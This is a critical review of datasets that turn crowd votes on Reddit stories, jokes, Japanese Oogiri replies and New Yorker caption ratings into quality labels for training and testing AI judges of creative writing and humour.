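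This filter removes near-ties, but a percentage is a poor guide to how much of a gap is luck. If 24 readers who like two stories equally each upvote one at random, the votes will split 14–10 or more unevenly about 54% of the time, so a pair that passes the filter may show no real preference. Small counts like these are common in LitBench, where many of the losing stories have close to 10 upvotes. A pair with 1,000 votes against 1,300 fails, although 2,300 independent voters with no preference would almost never produce that gap by chance. Reddit voters are not independent, so a large gap can also come from early luck, but the filter still keeps some very weak evidence and discards some that is much stronger.

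LitBench also requires the later story to have more votes, as Stanford Human Preferences does. This rule deals with the advantage that Ye and colleagues measured for early comments, but a later story can still get more readers than an earlier one. Suppose story A goes up 20 minutes after the prompt, and an early downvote pushes it far down the page. Story B appears two hours later, just before the prompt reaches Reddit's front page, and an early upvote puts it near the top. Most of the crowd that then arrives will see B and never scroll down to A. B is later and ends up with more votes, so LitBench labels it the better story.

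After these steps, the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of pairs, so a program could have been right that often by always picking the longer story. To prevent this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then deleted pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each size of difference. For example, if 300 winners were about 200 words longer than the losing story and 160 were about 200 words shorter, they would delete 140 of the pairs with longer winners. After this, picking the longer story is right only half the time.

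Length balancing removes the shortcut of picking the longer story, but it may also remove some information about quality. Some longer stories may have won because they had more fully developed characters and plots.

None of the filters accounts for a writer's existing followers or for readers who copy earlier votes. They also leave in instalments of serials, whose readers may be voting for the whole series. Spangher and colleagues found that being part of a serial was associated with story upvotes, and they classed it as a fact about how the story was posted.

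### Do the filters improve the labels?

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a small model, with about a billion parameters, on less carefully filtered data. One version of the data kept the minimum of 10 upvotes and the vote gap but dropped the time rule. It had 395,000 pairs, and the model trained on it reached only about 65% accuracy on the LitBench test. Another version used the time rule and the vote gap without length balancing. It had 1.03 million pairs, and the model trained on it reached about 70% accuracy and usually preferred the longer story. The model did better when trained on the full LitBench set than on either version, though that set is less than a twentieth the size of the larger one.

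The larger version seems to have dropped the 10-upvote minimum as well as the length balancing, so either could explain its lower accuracy.

The test is also somewhat circular. Its pairs had passed through the same filters as the full training set, so training on that set was the best preparation for them. A model that has learned to prefer long stories will score worse on a test where Fein and colleagues have made length useless as a cue. The results are good evidence that filtered votes predict other filtered votes better than raw votes do. Researchers would need to ask readers about the same stories to find out whether filtering also brings the labels closer to readers' considered opinions.

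### What 78% accuracy means

The main results compare models trained on LitBench with LLM judges not trained on it. The judges were leading or widely used models in early 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

| Judge | Test pairs in which it picked the higher-voted story |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on LitBench (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
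| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| Generative reward model trained to reason first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

Training makes judges much more accurate. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters is right 58% of the time, while a trained one of the same size is right more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge.

All of these figures measure how well a judge predicts votes, so a reader with excellent taste who disagreed with Reddit would get a low score. Fein and colleagues list six prompts for the LLM judges. In three they ask which story is better, and in the other three they ask which would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they chose the prompt whose answers best matched the votes on 500 training pairs. Some of the untrained judges may therefore have been predicting Reddit's votes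 rather than judging which story was better.

It is also unclear how close 78% is to the best possible score. If many pairs are like the one with 14 votes against 10, even a perfect judge of what Reddit users like would get some wrong. There is no human score for comparison, because the readers Fein and colleagues recruited judged only machine-written stories.

The drop from 78% to 72% for models that reason first is surprising, since writing out the reasoning usually helps in mathematics and coding. Fein and colleagues conclude that it adds noise when a model judges stories. The problem may instead be the explanations from which the model learned to reason. GPT-4.1 wrote them, and it picked the higher-voted story only 70% of the time. In *Beyond Correctness*, where the labels came from annotators rather than votes, reward models that reasoned first did much better than those that output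 a single score. The LitBench result may therefore be specific to these explanations or to votes, and it is weak evidence that reasoning harms literary judgement in general.

In the 2026 version, Fein and colleagues also tried to find out what voters reward. For each pair, they converted both stories into lists of numbers that represent their content, and took the difference. They trained a small network to describe these differences with 32 features, only a few of which apply to a typical pair, and used a language model to put each feature into words. A simple formula based on the features picked the winner 61.2% of the time.

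Stories did better if they described the protagonist's thoughts and feelings in detail, referred to themselves as stories, or had witty, ironic or darkly funny dialogue. They did worse if they had long passages of world-building. The largest weight was a penalty for stories that stayed focused on a first-person narrator's own perspective.

Fein and colleagues argue that these features show that the votes reflect writing quality, not just popularity. But the analysis used only the text of the stories, so it could not detect the effect of a well-known author or a lucky posting time. First-person narration is also a matter of taste, and plenty of good fiction uses it. The features account for only part of what the trained models learned, since 61.2% is well below 78%.

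### The human study

Fein and colleagues then tested whether their reward model could pick better stories among new ones without votes. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, then paired the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. Of the 46 crowd-workers mentioned earlier, 10 to 13 compared the stories in each pair.

In the 2025 version, the workers chose the story that the reward model scored higher 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. The paper does not explain the remaining 2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs. The 2026 version changes the figures to 56.4% and 43.6%, but the sentence that reports them breaks off after the second number, and the comparison with Claude is missing.

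A result of 56.4% is modest, given that the comparison was between the stories the model scored highest and lowest out of 64. If the scores follow a bell curve, those two stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two stories picked at random. If readers' preferences also follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend on the gap between the scores, the model's choice between two random stories would win only about 51.5% of the time. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the model would be of little use for choosing between two ordinary drafts.

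The sample was also small, with 40 pairs and 10 to 13 readers for each, or 400 to 520 judgements in total. If these were independent, the margin of error would be four or five points, and 56.4% would be clearly above chance. But judgements of the same pair are not independent, because readers will strongly favour the model's choice in some pairs and go against it in others. If the share of readers who agree with the model typically varies by 15 points from pair to pair, the margin grows to about 6.5 points, and 56.4% is barely distinguishable from chance, if at all.

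The comparison with Claude in the 2025 version was uneven. It used the pairs of stories that the reward model could most easily tell apart, and Claude judged those same pairs instead of choosing its own best and worst from the 64 stories. A fair comparison would let each judge choose its own best and worst, then ask readers about both sets of pairs.

There are also reasons to judge the 56.4% agreement less harshly. Stories that the same language model writes for the same prompt tend to be alike and competent, so readers may not have noticed much difference. The figure is also the share of individual choices that agreed with the reward model. In the image game described earlier, Reddit's scores matched the majority's choice much more often than individual players' choices. The majority of readers may likewise have agreed with the reward model on well over 56.4% of the story pairs.

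But disagreement among readers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared machine-written stories, and any two of them agreed on which was better 76.8% to 84.8% of the time. If readers agree that often, and equally often on every pair of stories, a judge that always sided with the majority would match individual choices roughly 87% to 92% of the time. The LitBench study used different stories, written by different models, so this range is only a loose guide to what was possible there.

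An appendix to the 2026 version reports a further test, with worse results. Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model on five sets of comparisons that Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had released to measure writing quality. Experts had labelled many of the texts, and most were AI-written or edits of AI drafts. The model was right on 52% of the 4,736 pairs overall. Its accuracy was between 47.2% and 53.8% on four of the sets, and 66.8% on the second smallest, which has 301 pairs.

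Fein and colleagues point out that these sets differ greatly from LitBench because they mostly compare edited drafts, not whole stories by human writers. That is a fair explanation for a low score. But people often want an automatic judge of creative writing to assess AI-written drafts, and a model trained on Reddit votes scored close to chance on these.

### Whose taste the votes record

The 2025 version says more about Reddit's users than the 2026 version. It cites reports that they are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and says that LitBench reflects the consensus of those groups. These reports describe Reddit as a whole, and the small share of users who vote on r/WritingPrompts may differ from the rest.

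Fein and colleagues also acknowledge that people upvote for reasons other than enjoyment. They cite research by Kasra Kassaeyan, who found that altruism and the wish to express one's individuality influence the decision to upvote. A reader might, for example, upvote a beginner's story to encourage its author. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation, and say that LitBench reduces creative quality to "a single axis of comparison".

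Humour is an odd item on a list of things beyond a story's merit, since it can be part of that merit. The problem is how much weight voters give it. Many of the winners that Fein and colleagues read relied on a twist or a joke. One winner, about a woman and her powerful captor, "Decimator", had humour they described as close to obscene, but they enjoyed it, as Reddit's voters had. A quiet story that builds a mood over several pages has less to offer someone scrolling through a dozen replies, so it may lose to one with a clever ending even if many of the same readers would prefer it in a book. LitBench cannot distinguish a taste for twists from a judgement that the story with the twist is better written.

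### When the label loses its origin

Later papers often use LitBench without these cautions. *UniCreative* (2026) uses it to check a reward model and wrongly describes LitBench's labels, which come from Reddit votes, as "expert-annotated pairwise preferences". *EnGRICH* (2026) correctly says that the judgements derive from Reddit stories. It also notes that the 2,480 records in the released test file include repeated comparisons, so the test has fewer than 2,480 distinct comparisons.

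*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a model trained on Reddit story votes as the standard for judging other models' output, but warns that a high score from that model is not the same as approval from human readers.

One of Fein and colleagues' prompts has also been used for a new purpose. In it, they told the judge to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes, and listed qualities that do well on Reddit, including originality, emotional impact and "clever twists or satisfying conclusions". This instruction was reasonable for LitBench, because the researchers could compare each prediction with the actual votes.

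*Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt to test whether pausing a model while it reasons, so that a person or another model can give it feedback, helps it write fiction. Wang and colleagues collected 20 samples and compared stories written with human feedback against stories from a model that was simply told to be creative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the winners by predicting which story would get more upvotes. They present the results as evidence that their method has potential for creative work between people and AI.

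With only 20 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. The choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. In the 2025 LitBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Reddit's votes on 73% of human-written pairs, but it agreed with readers on machine-written pairs no more often than chance. Wang and colleagues' stories had never been on Reddit, so the judge's predictions could not be checked against votes.

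## Joke votes on Reddit and on Japanese comedy sites

A joke takes seconds to read, so voters have less reason to skip it than a story. Votes on jokes should therefore better reflect what people enjoyed, although Reddit users often vote on posts they haven't opened. Jokes on r/Jokes also don't answer a shared prompt, so researchers have to compare jokes on unrelated subjects, often posted years apart to audiences of very different sizes. Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players write funny replies to a prompt, avoids this problem. Some sites that host it also hide vote counts until voting ends.

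### Turning upvotes into humour labels

*The rJokes Dataset* (Weller and Seppi, 2020) contains 573,335 jokes posted on r/Jokes between January 2008 and December 2019. Half of them scored 5 or less, and about a fifth got no upvotes. A score of 103 put a joke in the top tenth, and the highest score was 136,353.

A simple way to turn such lopsided numbers into labels is to choose a cut-off. For an earlier and smaller collection of almost 16,000 jokes from the same forum, Weller and Seppi (2019), in *Humor Detection*, chose 200 upvotes, which they considered a natural divide. They labelled the 2,025 jokes above it funny and the 13,884 below it not funny. The funny label covers jokes with very different scores. One, about a man who dreams he is a muffler and wakes up exhausted, got 276 upvotes. In another, an uncle asks his niece for a newspaper, she tells him to use her phone, and he kills a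 spider with it. That joke got 28,315 upvotes.

For the larger collection, Weller and Seppi kept more of this difference by having models predict the logarithm of the score. They describe the resulting scale as running from 0 to 10, which roughly fits natural logarithms. On that scale, the muffler joke gets 5.6, the phone joke 10.3, and a joke with the median score of 5 about 1.6. Going from 5 to 50 upvotes counts as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000. The gap between 100,000 and 110,000, which Weller and Seppi consider a negligible difference in humour, shrinks to 0.1.

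Taking the logarithm of vote counts makes them easier to predict but does not remove the effect of exposure. If a good position on the page brings a joke ten times as many readers and ten times as many votes, its label rises by 2.3 even if the joke is no funnier.

The labels are least informative for the lowest-scoring jokes. Weller and Seppi left scores of zero unchanged, and the logarithm of 1 is also zero, so jokes with no upvotes and jokes with one appear to get the same label. Reddit also doesn't let a post's score fall below zero, so a joke that fifty people downvoted can get the same label as one that hardly anybody saw.

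### How well the text predicts the score

Weller and Seppi trained three language models, all released in 2018 or 2019, to predict the logarithm of a joke's score from its text. The best was RoBERTa, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual values and a typical error of 1.61. If the logarithms are natural, its predictions were typically off by a factor of five, so a joke predicted to get 100 upvotes could easily get 20 or 500.

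With a correlation of 0.47, the model would pick the higher-scoring of two random jokes about 66% of the time, if both sets of numbers follow bell curves. The predictions account for about 22% of the variation in the logarithms. The rest includes luck, timing and anything about the jokes that the models failed to capture, and the study can't separate these. Newer models would probably do better, but as with LitBench, the best possible result is unknown.

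Weller and Seppi acknowledge that upvotes are an imperfect measure of humour. They "do not claim that these jokes are representative for the human race", only of a group of several million Reddit users. Even that is generous, since r/Jokes had more than 17 million members at the time and half the jokes scored 5 or less. For most jokes, the score reflects the reactions of a tiny part of the membership.

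### Growth, removals and reposts

The forum's growth strongly affected scores. Users posted 84 of the collected jokes in 2008 and 122,309 in 2019. The best joke of 2008 got 26 upvotes, and the best joke of 2010 got 199. With a cut-off of 200, every joke from the forum's first three years would count as not funny. Weller and Seppi therefore excluded everything posted before 2016 from their prediction task, which left 432,457 jokes. They call this an imperfect solution. It reduces the effect of growth but doesn't correct for the hour a joke was posted or what was in the news that day. Donald Trump was the most mentioned name or group in every year from 2016 to 2019, and a joke about a politician may do well for a week and badly a year later.

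Spangher and colleagues built their own task from about a million r/Jokes posts. To account for differences between jokes, they divided the jokes into groups, assigned labels within each group and discarded the middle scores. Each joke is therefore compared only with others in its group, but discarding the middle scores also makes the task easier.

Moderators and joke writers affect which jokes have a score. Weller and Seppi discarded 463,707 posts, more than 40% of those they had scraped, mostly because somebody had deleted or removed the text. Some writers may have deleted jokes that flopped, which would leave too few failures in the collection. Moderators may also have removed popular jokes that broke a rule.

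Rules also affect how much competition a joke faces. On r/Jokes, users posted about 335 of the collected jokes a day in 2019. The subreddit r/wheredidthesodago, which publishes captioned clips from television adverts, had about a million subscribers in 2018, but its moderators review every post and only 361 appeared that year. Those posts had an average score of 9,044. The typical r/Jokes post scored far lower because it competed with hundreds of others on the same day and most readers never saw it. The gap in scores therefore exaggerates any difference in how funny the posts were.

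Reposts cause a different problem, and Weller and Seppi do not mention removing them. If three users post the same pun in different months and get 3, 60 and 9,000 upvotes, the data has three labels for one text. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model may also rely on the label it has already seen instead of assessing the joke. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) took steps to limit such overlap when they used votes from r/Jokes. They also warn that visibility and timing affect these labels.

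Reposts could help measure that effect. Because the words are the same, any difference in score must come from the circumstances, including that some readers already know the joke. Weller and Seppi did not make this comparison.

### Reddit's jokes and other judges

In their 2019 study, Weller and Seppi checked the labels against the judgments of people outside the forum. They recruited 199 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant answered the question "do you find this joke humorous?" for about 30 jokes, and the researchers took the majority answer as the verdict on each joke.

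Weller and Seppi describe their result for complete jokes, 66.3%, in two ways. Their table presents it as accuracy, which would mean that the majority agreed with the Reddit label on 66.3% of jokes. In the text, they say that people found 66.3% of the jokes humorous, which would not measure agreement. Accuracy seems more likely. Participants who saw only the set-up got 49.3%, about what they would get by guessing on a test with equal numbers of funny and unfunny jokes, and those who saw only the punchline got 59.2%.

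On the same test, a model trained on the labels reached 72.4%. Weller and Seppi suggest that it had learned the humour of r/Jokes users, which the general public doesn't fully share. It may also have learned things that attract votes without making a joke funnier, such as a popular topic. A small panel is also an unreliable guide. In *ExPUNations* (2022), a study of puns, annotators agreed moderately well on whether a text was a joke, but their ratings of its funniness were only weakly correlated.

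Tikhonov and Ivanov tested whether what a model learns from Reddit's votes also applies to jokes that people have judged directly. They used three sets of comparisons:

- pairs of jokes from the 2019 Reddit collection, with the votes deciding the winner
- human-written and AI-written jokes labelled by assessors recruited through Scale AI, a data-labelling company
- AI-written one-liners that visitors compared on Humor Arena, a website that Tikhonov and Ivanov built

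The researchers used a language model to describe how the jokes in each pair differed, and condensed its descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. They then used a language model to judge which joke in a pair showed more of each feature, and fitted a simple formula to predict the winner. The table gives the percentage of pairs each formula predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

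| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on Scale AI labels | Tested on Humor Arena choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI labels | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena choices | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The formula trained on Reddit did very well on Reddit and no better than chance elsewhere. But the formula trained on the assessors' labels predicted Reddit's votes correctly 72% of the time, better than it predicted the assessors' own labels. So the votes reflect qualities that people enjoy outside Reddit. A system trained on the votes can still miss those qualities, because other patterns on the forum predict the votes better.

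The jokes also differ, which may explain some of the drop. Humor Arena contains only AI-written one-liners, and nearly all of them may share a feature that separates good jokes from bad ones on r/Jokes. The model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit story votes had similar trouble with comparisons of mostly AI-written text. When Tikhonov and Ivanov entered a joke-writing competition with human judges, they used the Humor Arena choices to select their jokes. Their system came first in English and Chinese.

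### Testing theories of humour on upvotes

If upvotes measure funniness, jokes with the features that make people laugh should get more upvotes. Schneebeli (2025), in *Humour appreciation in the subreddit r/wheredidthesodago*, tested this on all 361 of the subreddit's posts from 2018. Each post pairs a short, silent clip from an advert (a GIF) with a caption meant to make it funny.

According to incongruity theory, people laugh when they notice something that violates their expectations. Many versions add that they must also be able to make sense of the mismatch. Schneebeli measured incongruity by how closely the caption matched the clip. At the lowest level, all the caption's content words describe things in the clip, as in one about children who are overexcited about a heated ice-cream scoop. At the middle level, only some do, as when a caption describes girls playing with a broom as a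 tough round of quidditch, the flying-broomstick sport from *Harry Potter*. At the highest level, none do, and the caption presents the clip as something else entirely. Average scores rose from 7,437 at the lowest level to 8,933 at the middle and 11,523 at the highest.

Benign violation theory, which Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010, holds that people are amused when something breaks a rule or norm but seems harmless. Schneebeli looked for taboo subjects such as sex, death, addiction and bodily functions. Posts on these subjects averaged 11,409, compared with 7,832 for the others. The ten posts with insulting or derogatory language averaged 20,940.

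These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a few huge scores can pull up the average of a whole group, and four of the five most popular posts in the subreddit's history appeared that year. Schneebeli classified all the posts herself and reports no margins of error. The taboo test also covers only half of the theory, because it records whether a post breaks a norm but not whether readers found the violation harmless. Most violations on a moderated comedy forum are probably harmless, so the data contain few harmful ones for comparison.

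She also tested whether the format of a post mattered and concluded that it did not, since she counts any correlation below 0.30 as little or none. Caption length had almost no correlation with the score (0.06), while clip length had a correlation of 0.25 and frame rate 0.23. With 361 posts, though, a correlation of 0.25 is unlikely to be due to chance. Longer clips did somewhat better, the opposite of what she had expected.

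Her most informative comparison uses 17 clips that each appeared in two to four posts with different captions, so the quality of the clip cannot explain why one post did better than another. If incongruity drives the score, the post with the most incongruous caption should win. In five of the 17 sets, all the captions were equally incongruous. In the other twelve, the most incongruous caption won six times and the least incongruous won six times. Taboo predicted the winner no better, with the taboo post winning four of the nine sets that allowed a comparison.

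Schneebeli concludes that incongruity and taboo matter but are neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The twelve sets show that they are not sufficient, but are too few to show that incongruity has no effect. If more incongruous captions had a 70% chance of winning each such contest, they would still win six or fewer out of twelve about 12% of the time.

The sets cannot show how much of a score comes from the joke and how much from luck, because that would require comparing identical posts. Two posts with the same clip have different captions, so they are different jokes. They also went up on different days, and readers of the later one may have been tired of the clip. When the less incongruous caption won, it may have been wittier or may have had a better start.

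*What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024) reports a similar link between humour theories and scores on r/ProgrammerHumor. Posts that human labellers matched to a theory of humour scored higher than posts they did not understand or took for spam, though almost any joke should outscore spam. The advantage was particularly large for incongruity. According to the study, early votes also create a "winner takes all" effect that makes scores hard to predict.

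### Oogiri with visible and hidden votes

In one Oogiri prompt, players wrote a line for a taxi driver who has gained special powers. In one reply, the driver offers to make the traffic jam disappear. Like writers on r/WritingPrompts, the players all respond to the same prompt, but their replies are only a line long.

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took prompts and replies from two Oogiri websites with different voting rules. On Bokete, users can see other people's replies and the current vote counts while they post and vote, so early replies have an advantage and herding can affect the counts. Oogiri-Chaya hides players' replies from each other until the submission period ends, and hides the vote counts during voting.

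Sakabe and colleagues say that Oogiri-Chaya's design eliminates these biases, and that a low vote count there almost certainly means people found the reply unfunny. But hiding vote counts doesn't remove position bias unless the site also shuffles the replies for each voter. The researchers chose prompts with at least 100 replies, and few people are likely to read that many with equal care.

To compare votes with independent judgements, the researchers chose 100 text prompts and 100 image prompts whose top replies were popular. For each prompt, they took the replies with the most votes, an average number and the fewest. Four native Japanese speakers, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, rated each reply from 0 (not funny at all) to 4 (extremely funny). Each rater saw only one reply per prompt, so they could not compare replies to the same prompt.

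The most-voted replies had an average rating of 2.56, the middle ones 1.91 and the least-voted ones 1.23. The method section clearly defines these three groups by votes on the original websites. However, a caption in the paper describes the best and worst human replies as those that the annotators rated highest and lowest, which would make the result circular.

Four raters are too few to settle how funny a single reply is, but averages over 200 replies are much more reliable. The votes evidently reflect what strangers find funny. But the test is easy because it compares the extremes of each contest. Assuming the ratings follow bell curves, one can estimate from their averages and spread that the most-voted reply would be rated above the least-voted one about 92% of the time, and above the middle one about 76% of the time. Scores in the Reddit image game were likewise a good guide only when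 they were far apart. The study doesn't test whether the reply in first place is funnier than the one in fifth.

The study by Sakabe and colleagues also does not show whether hiding the votes makes them more accurate, because they report results separately for text and image prompts but not for the two websites. The gap between the most-voted and least-voted replies was almost the same for text (1.34 points) and for images (1.32). These figures cannot be used to compare the sites, even though text prompts made up most of the pool from Oogiri-Chaya and image prompts most of the pool from Bokete. The final 200 prompts were those with the most popular top replies, and they do not report how many came from each site.

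### Relatable to people, novel to models

The raters also scored each reply on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence and empathy. Empathy, meaning how easily a reader can relate to the reply, had the strongest correlation with funniness. The most-voted replies beat the least-voted ones by 1.1 points on empathy and 1.0 on clarity, but by only 0.5 on novelty. Raters who enjoyed a reply may have given it higher marks for everything, but that wouldn't explain why the gap was so much smaller for novelty than for empathy.

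Sakabe and colleagues deliberately paired some prompts with replies that had won the most votes under a different prompt. People rated these misplaced replies 0.68 for funniness on average, lower than the 0.98 they gave to serious answers by GPT-4.1. The misplaced replies were still fairly novel, at 2.38, but they no longer made sense, and surprise alone was not enough to make them funny.

Three language models rated the same replies with the same instructions, and their funniness ratings depended most on novelty. They rated the misplaced replies between 2.18 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 3.29 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27 overall, and at close to zero among the replies with the most votes. GPT-4.1 rated the three groups of human replies almost equally, with averages of 2.64, 2.60 and 2.46.

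The researchers report that the models put the human replies in the right order 51% to 54% of the time, and interpret this as some ability to recognise funnier replies. They don't say whether they counted the order of two replies or of all three. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right but only 17% of complete orders. GPT-4.1's nearly identical averages suggest that the figures are for pairs, in which case the models did little better than guessing.

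The models also overrated AI-written replies. People rated these between the middle and least-voted human replies, with averages from 1.50 to 1.80. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.79 to 2.95, above the human replies with the most votes. Newer models may judge humour better, but the website votes matched what people found funny much better than these three models' ratings did.

### A hundred voters, two votes per reply

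Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Oogiri-Master*, built a larger test from a third website, Oogiri Sogo, which also hides vote counts until voting ends. They object to data from Bokete partly because Bokete prompts had only about eight replies on average, so voters might pick the least bad reply instead of a funny one. They kept 908 Oogiri Sogo prompts with at least 100 votes each and an average of about 96 replies.

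Voters looked through the replies to a prompt and voted for those they found funny. The paper's abstract wrongly says that about 100 people independently rated each reply. Each prompt received an average of 172 votes, or 1.8 per reply, and the top reply received an average of 10.3. More replies give voters more choice but spread their votes more thinly.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. If 172 votes were spread at random over 96 replies, about 16 replies would get none and the highest-scoring reply would get about six. The top reply's average of 10.3 is well above that, which is good evidence that voters liked it. A score of zero is much weaker evidence that a reply is unfunny, but Murakami and colleagues use zero-vote replies as their examples of unfunny ones.

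Crowd-workers also took the test, with 21 people answering each question and the most common answer counting. In one task, they saw four replies to a prompt: one highly voted, one with no votes, and two that had done well under other prompts. They chose the highly voted reply 68% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In another task, they saw one reply at a time and labelled it funny or not funny. They agreed with the votes on only 54.5% of replies, where guessing would give 50%.

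The contrast suggests that votes are better for ranking replies than for identifying which ones are funny. People have different thresholds for calling something funny, and a vote for the best of 96 replies doesn't reveal the voter's threshold. Murakami and colleagues suggest that the workers may also have differed from the website's users in age and interests, but had no data to check this. The workers earned 10 yen for every 20 answers, which gave them little reason to think hard, though the researchers excluded workers who failed attention checks.

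Some models came close to the crowd-workers. In the task with four replies, Claude Opus 4 chose the highly voted one 70% of the time, GPT-5 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46%. These results look better than those of Sakabe and colleagues, where models gave high marks to misplaced replies. Models may be better at detecting a reply that doesn't fit when they can compare it with one that does.

Murakami and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish the top three replies to each prompt from replies with no votes. The top replies were slightly shorter, averaging 14 characters rather than 16. GPT-5 rated a sample of 2,000 replies on qualities drawn from theories of humour. The two groups differed most in shifts of perspective, followed by ambiguity and by incongruity that the reader can resolve. They differed less in benign violation, and hardly at all in unpredictability as measured by a language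 model.

Even the larger differences were modest. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random top reply would be rated higher than a random zero-vote reply about 64% of the time for shifts of perspective, 60% for resolved incongruity and 58% for benign violation. GPT-5 supplied these ratings, so they also depend on how well it understood the jokes.

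## Crowd ratings in the New Yorker caption contest

Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to send one in. Visitors to a rating page then mark each caption they see as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. Unlike the Oogiri votes, these ratings record when someone finds a joke unfunny. The magazine's editors also choose finalists from the same entries, so researchers can compare the crowd's ratings with expert judgement.

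*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the contest's finalists are chosen. More than 6,000 captions arrive in an average week. Editorial staff first remove entries that are not humorous, are offensive or contain personal information. The crowd rates the rest, and the editors use the ratings when they choose three finalists. Readers then vote for the winner, according to *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022).

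Zhang and colleagues released a dataset of 284 million ratings of more than 2.2 million captions, from 365 contests over about eight years. The possible ratings are unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) and funny (3), and a caption's score is the average of its ratings. The overall average was 1.21. The ten highest-rated captions in each contest averaged 1.82, still below "somewhat funny".

### How the site decides what to show

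If the site spread its ratings evenly, each caption would get about 129, and visitors would spend most of their time on weak jokes. Instead, it uses a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried. The basic version that Zhang and colleagues give assigns each caption a priority:

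$$\text{priority}=\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N^2)}{N}}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the caption's average rating so far and $N is its number of ratings. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and this bonus shrinks as ratings come in. The site shows the caption with the highest priority, records the visitor's rating and recalculates.

Suppose caption A averages 1.2 after 30 ratings and caption B averages 1.8 after 3,000. Adding a bonus of 0.74 to A and 0.11 to B gives priorities of 1.94 and 1.91. The site shows A next, because 30 ratings are too few to rule out that A is good. If A's average stays at 1.2, about four more ratings will put it behind B. The site doesn't follow this order exactly, since it sends captions to visitors in batches and used a different bandit formula in some contests.

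Captions in the top 5% received an average of 821 ratings, and those in the bottom half about 85. The top 5%, about 300 captions per contest, received roughly a third of all the ratings.

### What the extra ratings buy

The standard error measures how far a caption's average is likely to be from the average it would get if the whole crowd rated it. It equals the spread of individual ratings divided by the square root of their number. If 40% of raters find a caption unfunny, 40% somewhat funny and 20% funny, its average is 1.8 and the spread (the standard deviation) is about 0.75. With 30 ratings and with 3,000, the standard errors are:

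$$\frac{0.75}{\sqrt{30}}\approx 0.14 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.75}{\sqrt{3000}}\approx 0.014$$

The usual margin is two standard errors either way. With 30 ratings, the caption's true average could be from about 1.5 to 2.1, which is the difference between a good entry and one of the best of the week. With 3,000 ratings, the range is 1.77 to 1.83.

The bandit algorithm makes the average ratings of the top captions much more precise and those of the weak captions only slightly less precise. For a caption like this one, going from 129 ratings to 821 cuts the standard error from 0.066 to 0.026. The ratings of a typical weak caption, which most people mark as unfunny, have a spread of about 0.5, so going from 129 ratings to 85 raises the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.054. Two weak captions still need averages about 0.15 apart before anyone can be confident which is better, so the exact order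 of the lower half means little.

Zhang and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by building preference pairs only from captions whose average ratings differ by at least three times the combined standard error. (They write "standard deviation", but three times the spread of individual ratings would usually be wider than the whole scale.) Two captions with 30 ratings each would need to be about 0.6 apart, and two with 3,000 each about 0.06. This is a better filter than LitBench's percentage rule because the required gap depends on how much evidence there is.

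### Which earlier problems the design removes

A caption's score is the average of all its ratings, including the unfavourable ones, so unlike a Reddit score, it doesn't depend on how many people saw the caption. Showing a caption to ten times as many people makes its average more precise but not higher. Visitors also see the caption as they rate it, and all the captions in a contest are for the same cartoon.

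Zhang and colleagues do not mention visitors seeing one another's ratings. If they don't see them, herding has no way to start.

The ratings are still not fully independent judgements, because earlier ratings affect which captions people see. A visitor who has just read ten strong captions may rate an average one more harshly than a visitor who has read ten bad ones. The algorithm can also leave a good caption with an unfairly low average. If it gets a few harsh early ratings, the site shows it less often, so it has less chance to recover. A bad caption with generous early ratings is shown more often, and the extra ratings soon bring its average down. The uncertainty bonus limits the effect of harsh early ratings, since even captions in the bottom half end up with dozens of ratings.

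As with the 106 students who rated poems, a precise average is no evidence that the crowd's taste is a good measure of quality.

### The crowd and the editors

The editors see the crowd's ratings before they choose the finalists, so their choices are not an independent check on the crowd. If finalists have high ratings, that may be partly because the editors followed the ratings.

Researchers also can't easily measure how often the crowd and the editors agree if they have already selected captions by their ratings. Spangher and colleagues compare each contest's three finalists with the crowd's 20 highest-rated captions among the rest. Of the captions in this set with at least 100 ratings, 90% had a positive crowd label, compared with 50% in their full data. They warn that this results from how they built the set. The set is a demanding test of what distinguishes the editors' choices from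 other popular captions, but it cannot give an agreement rate for all entries.

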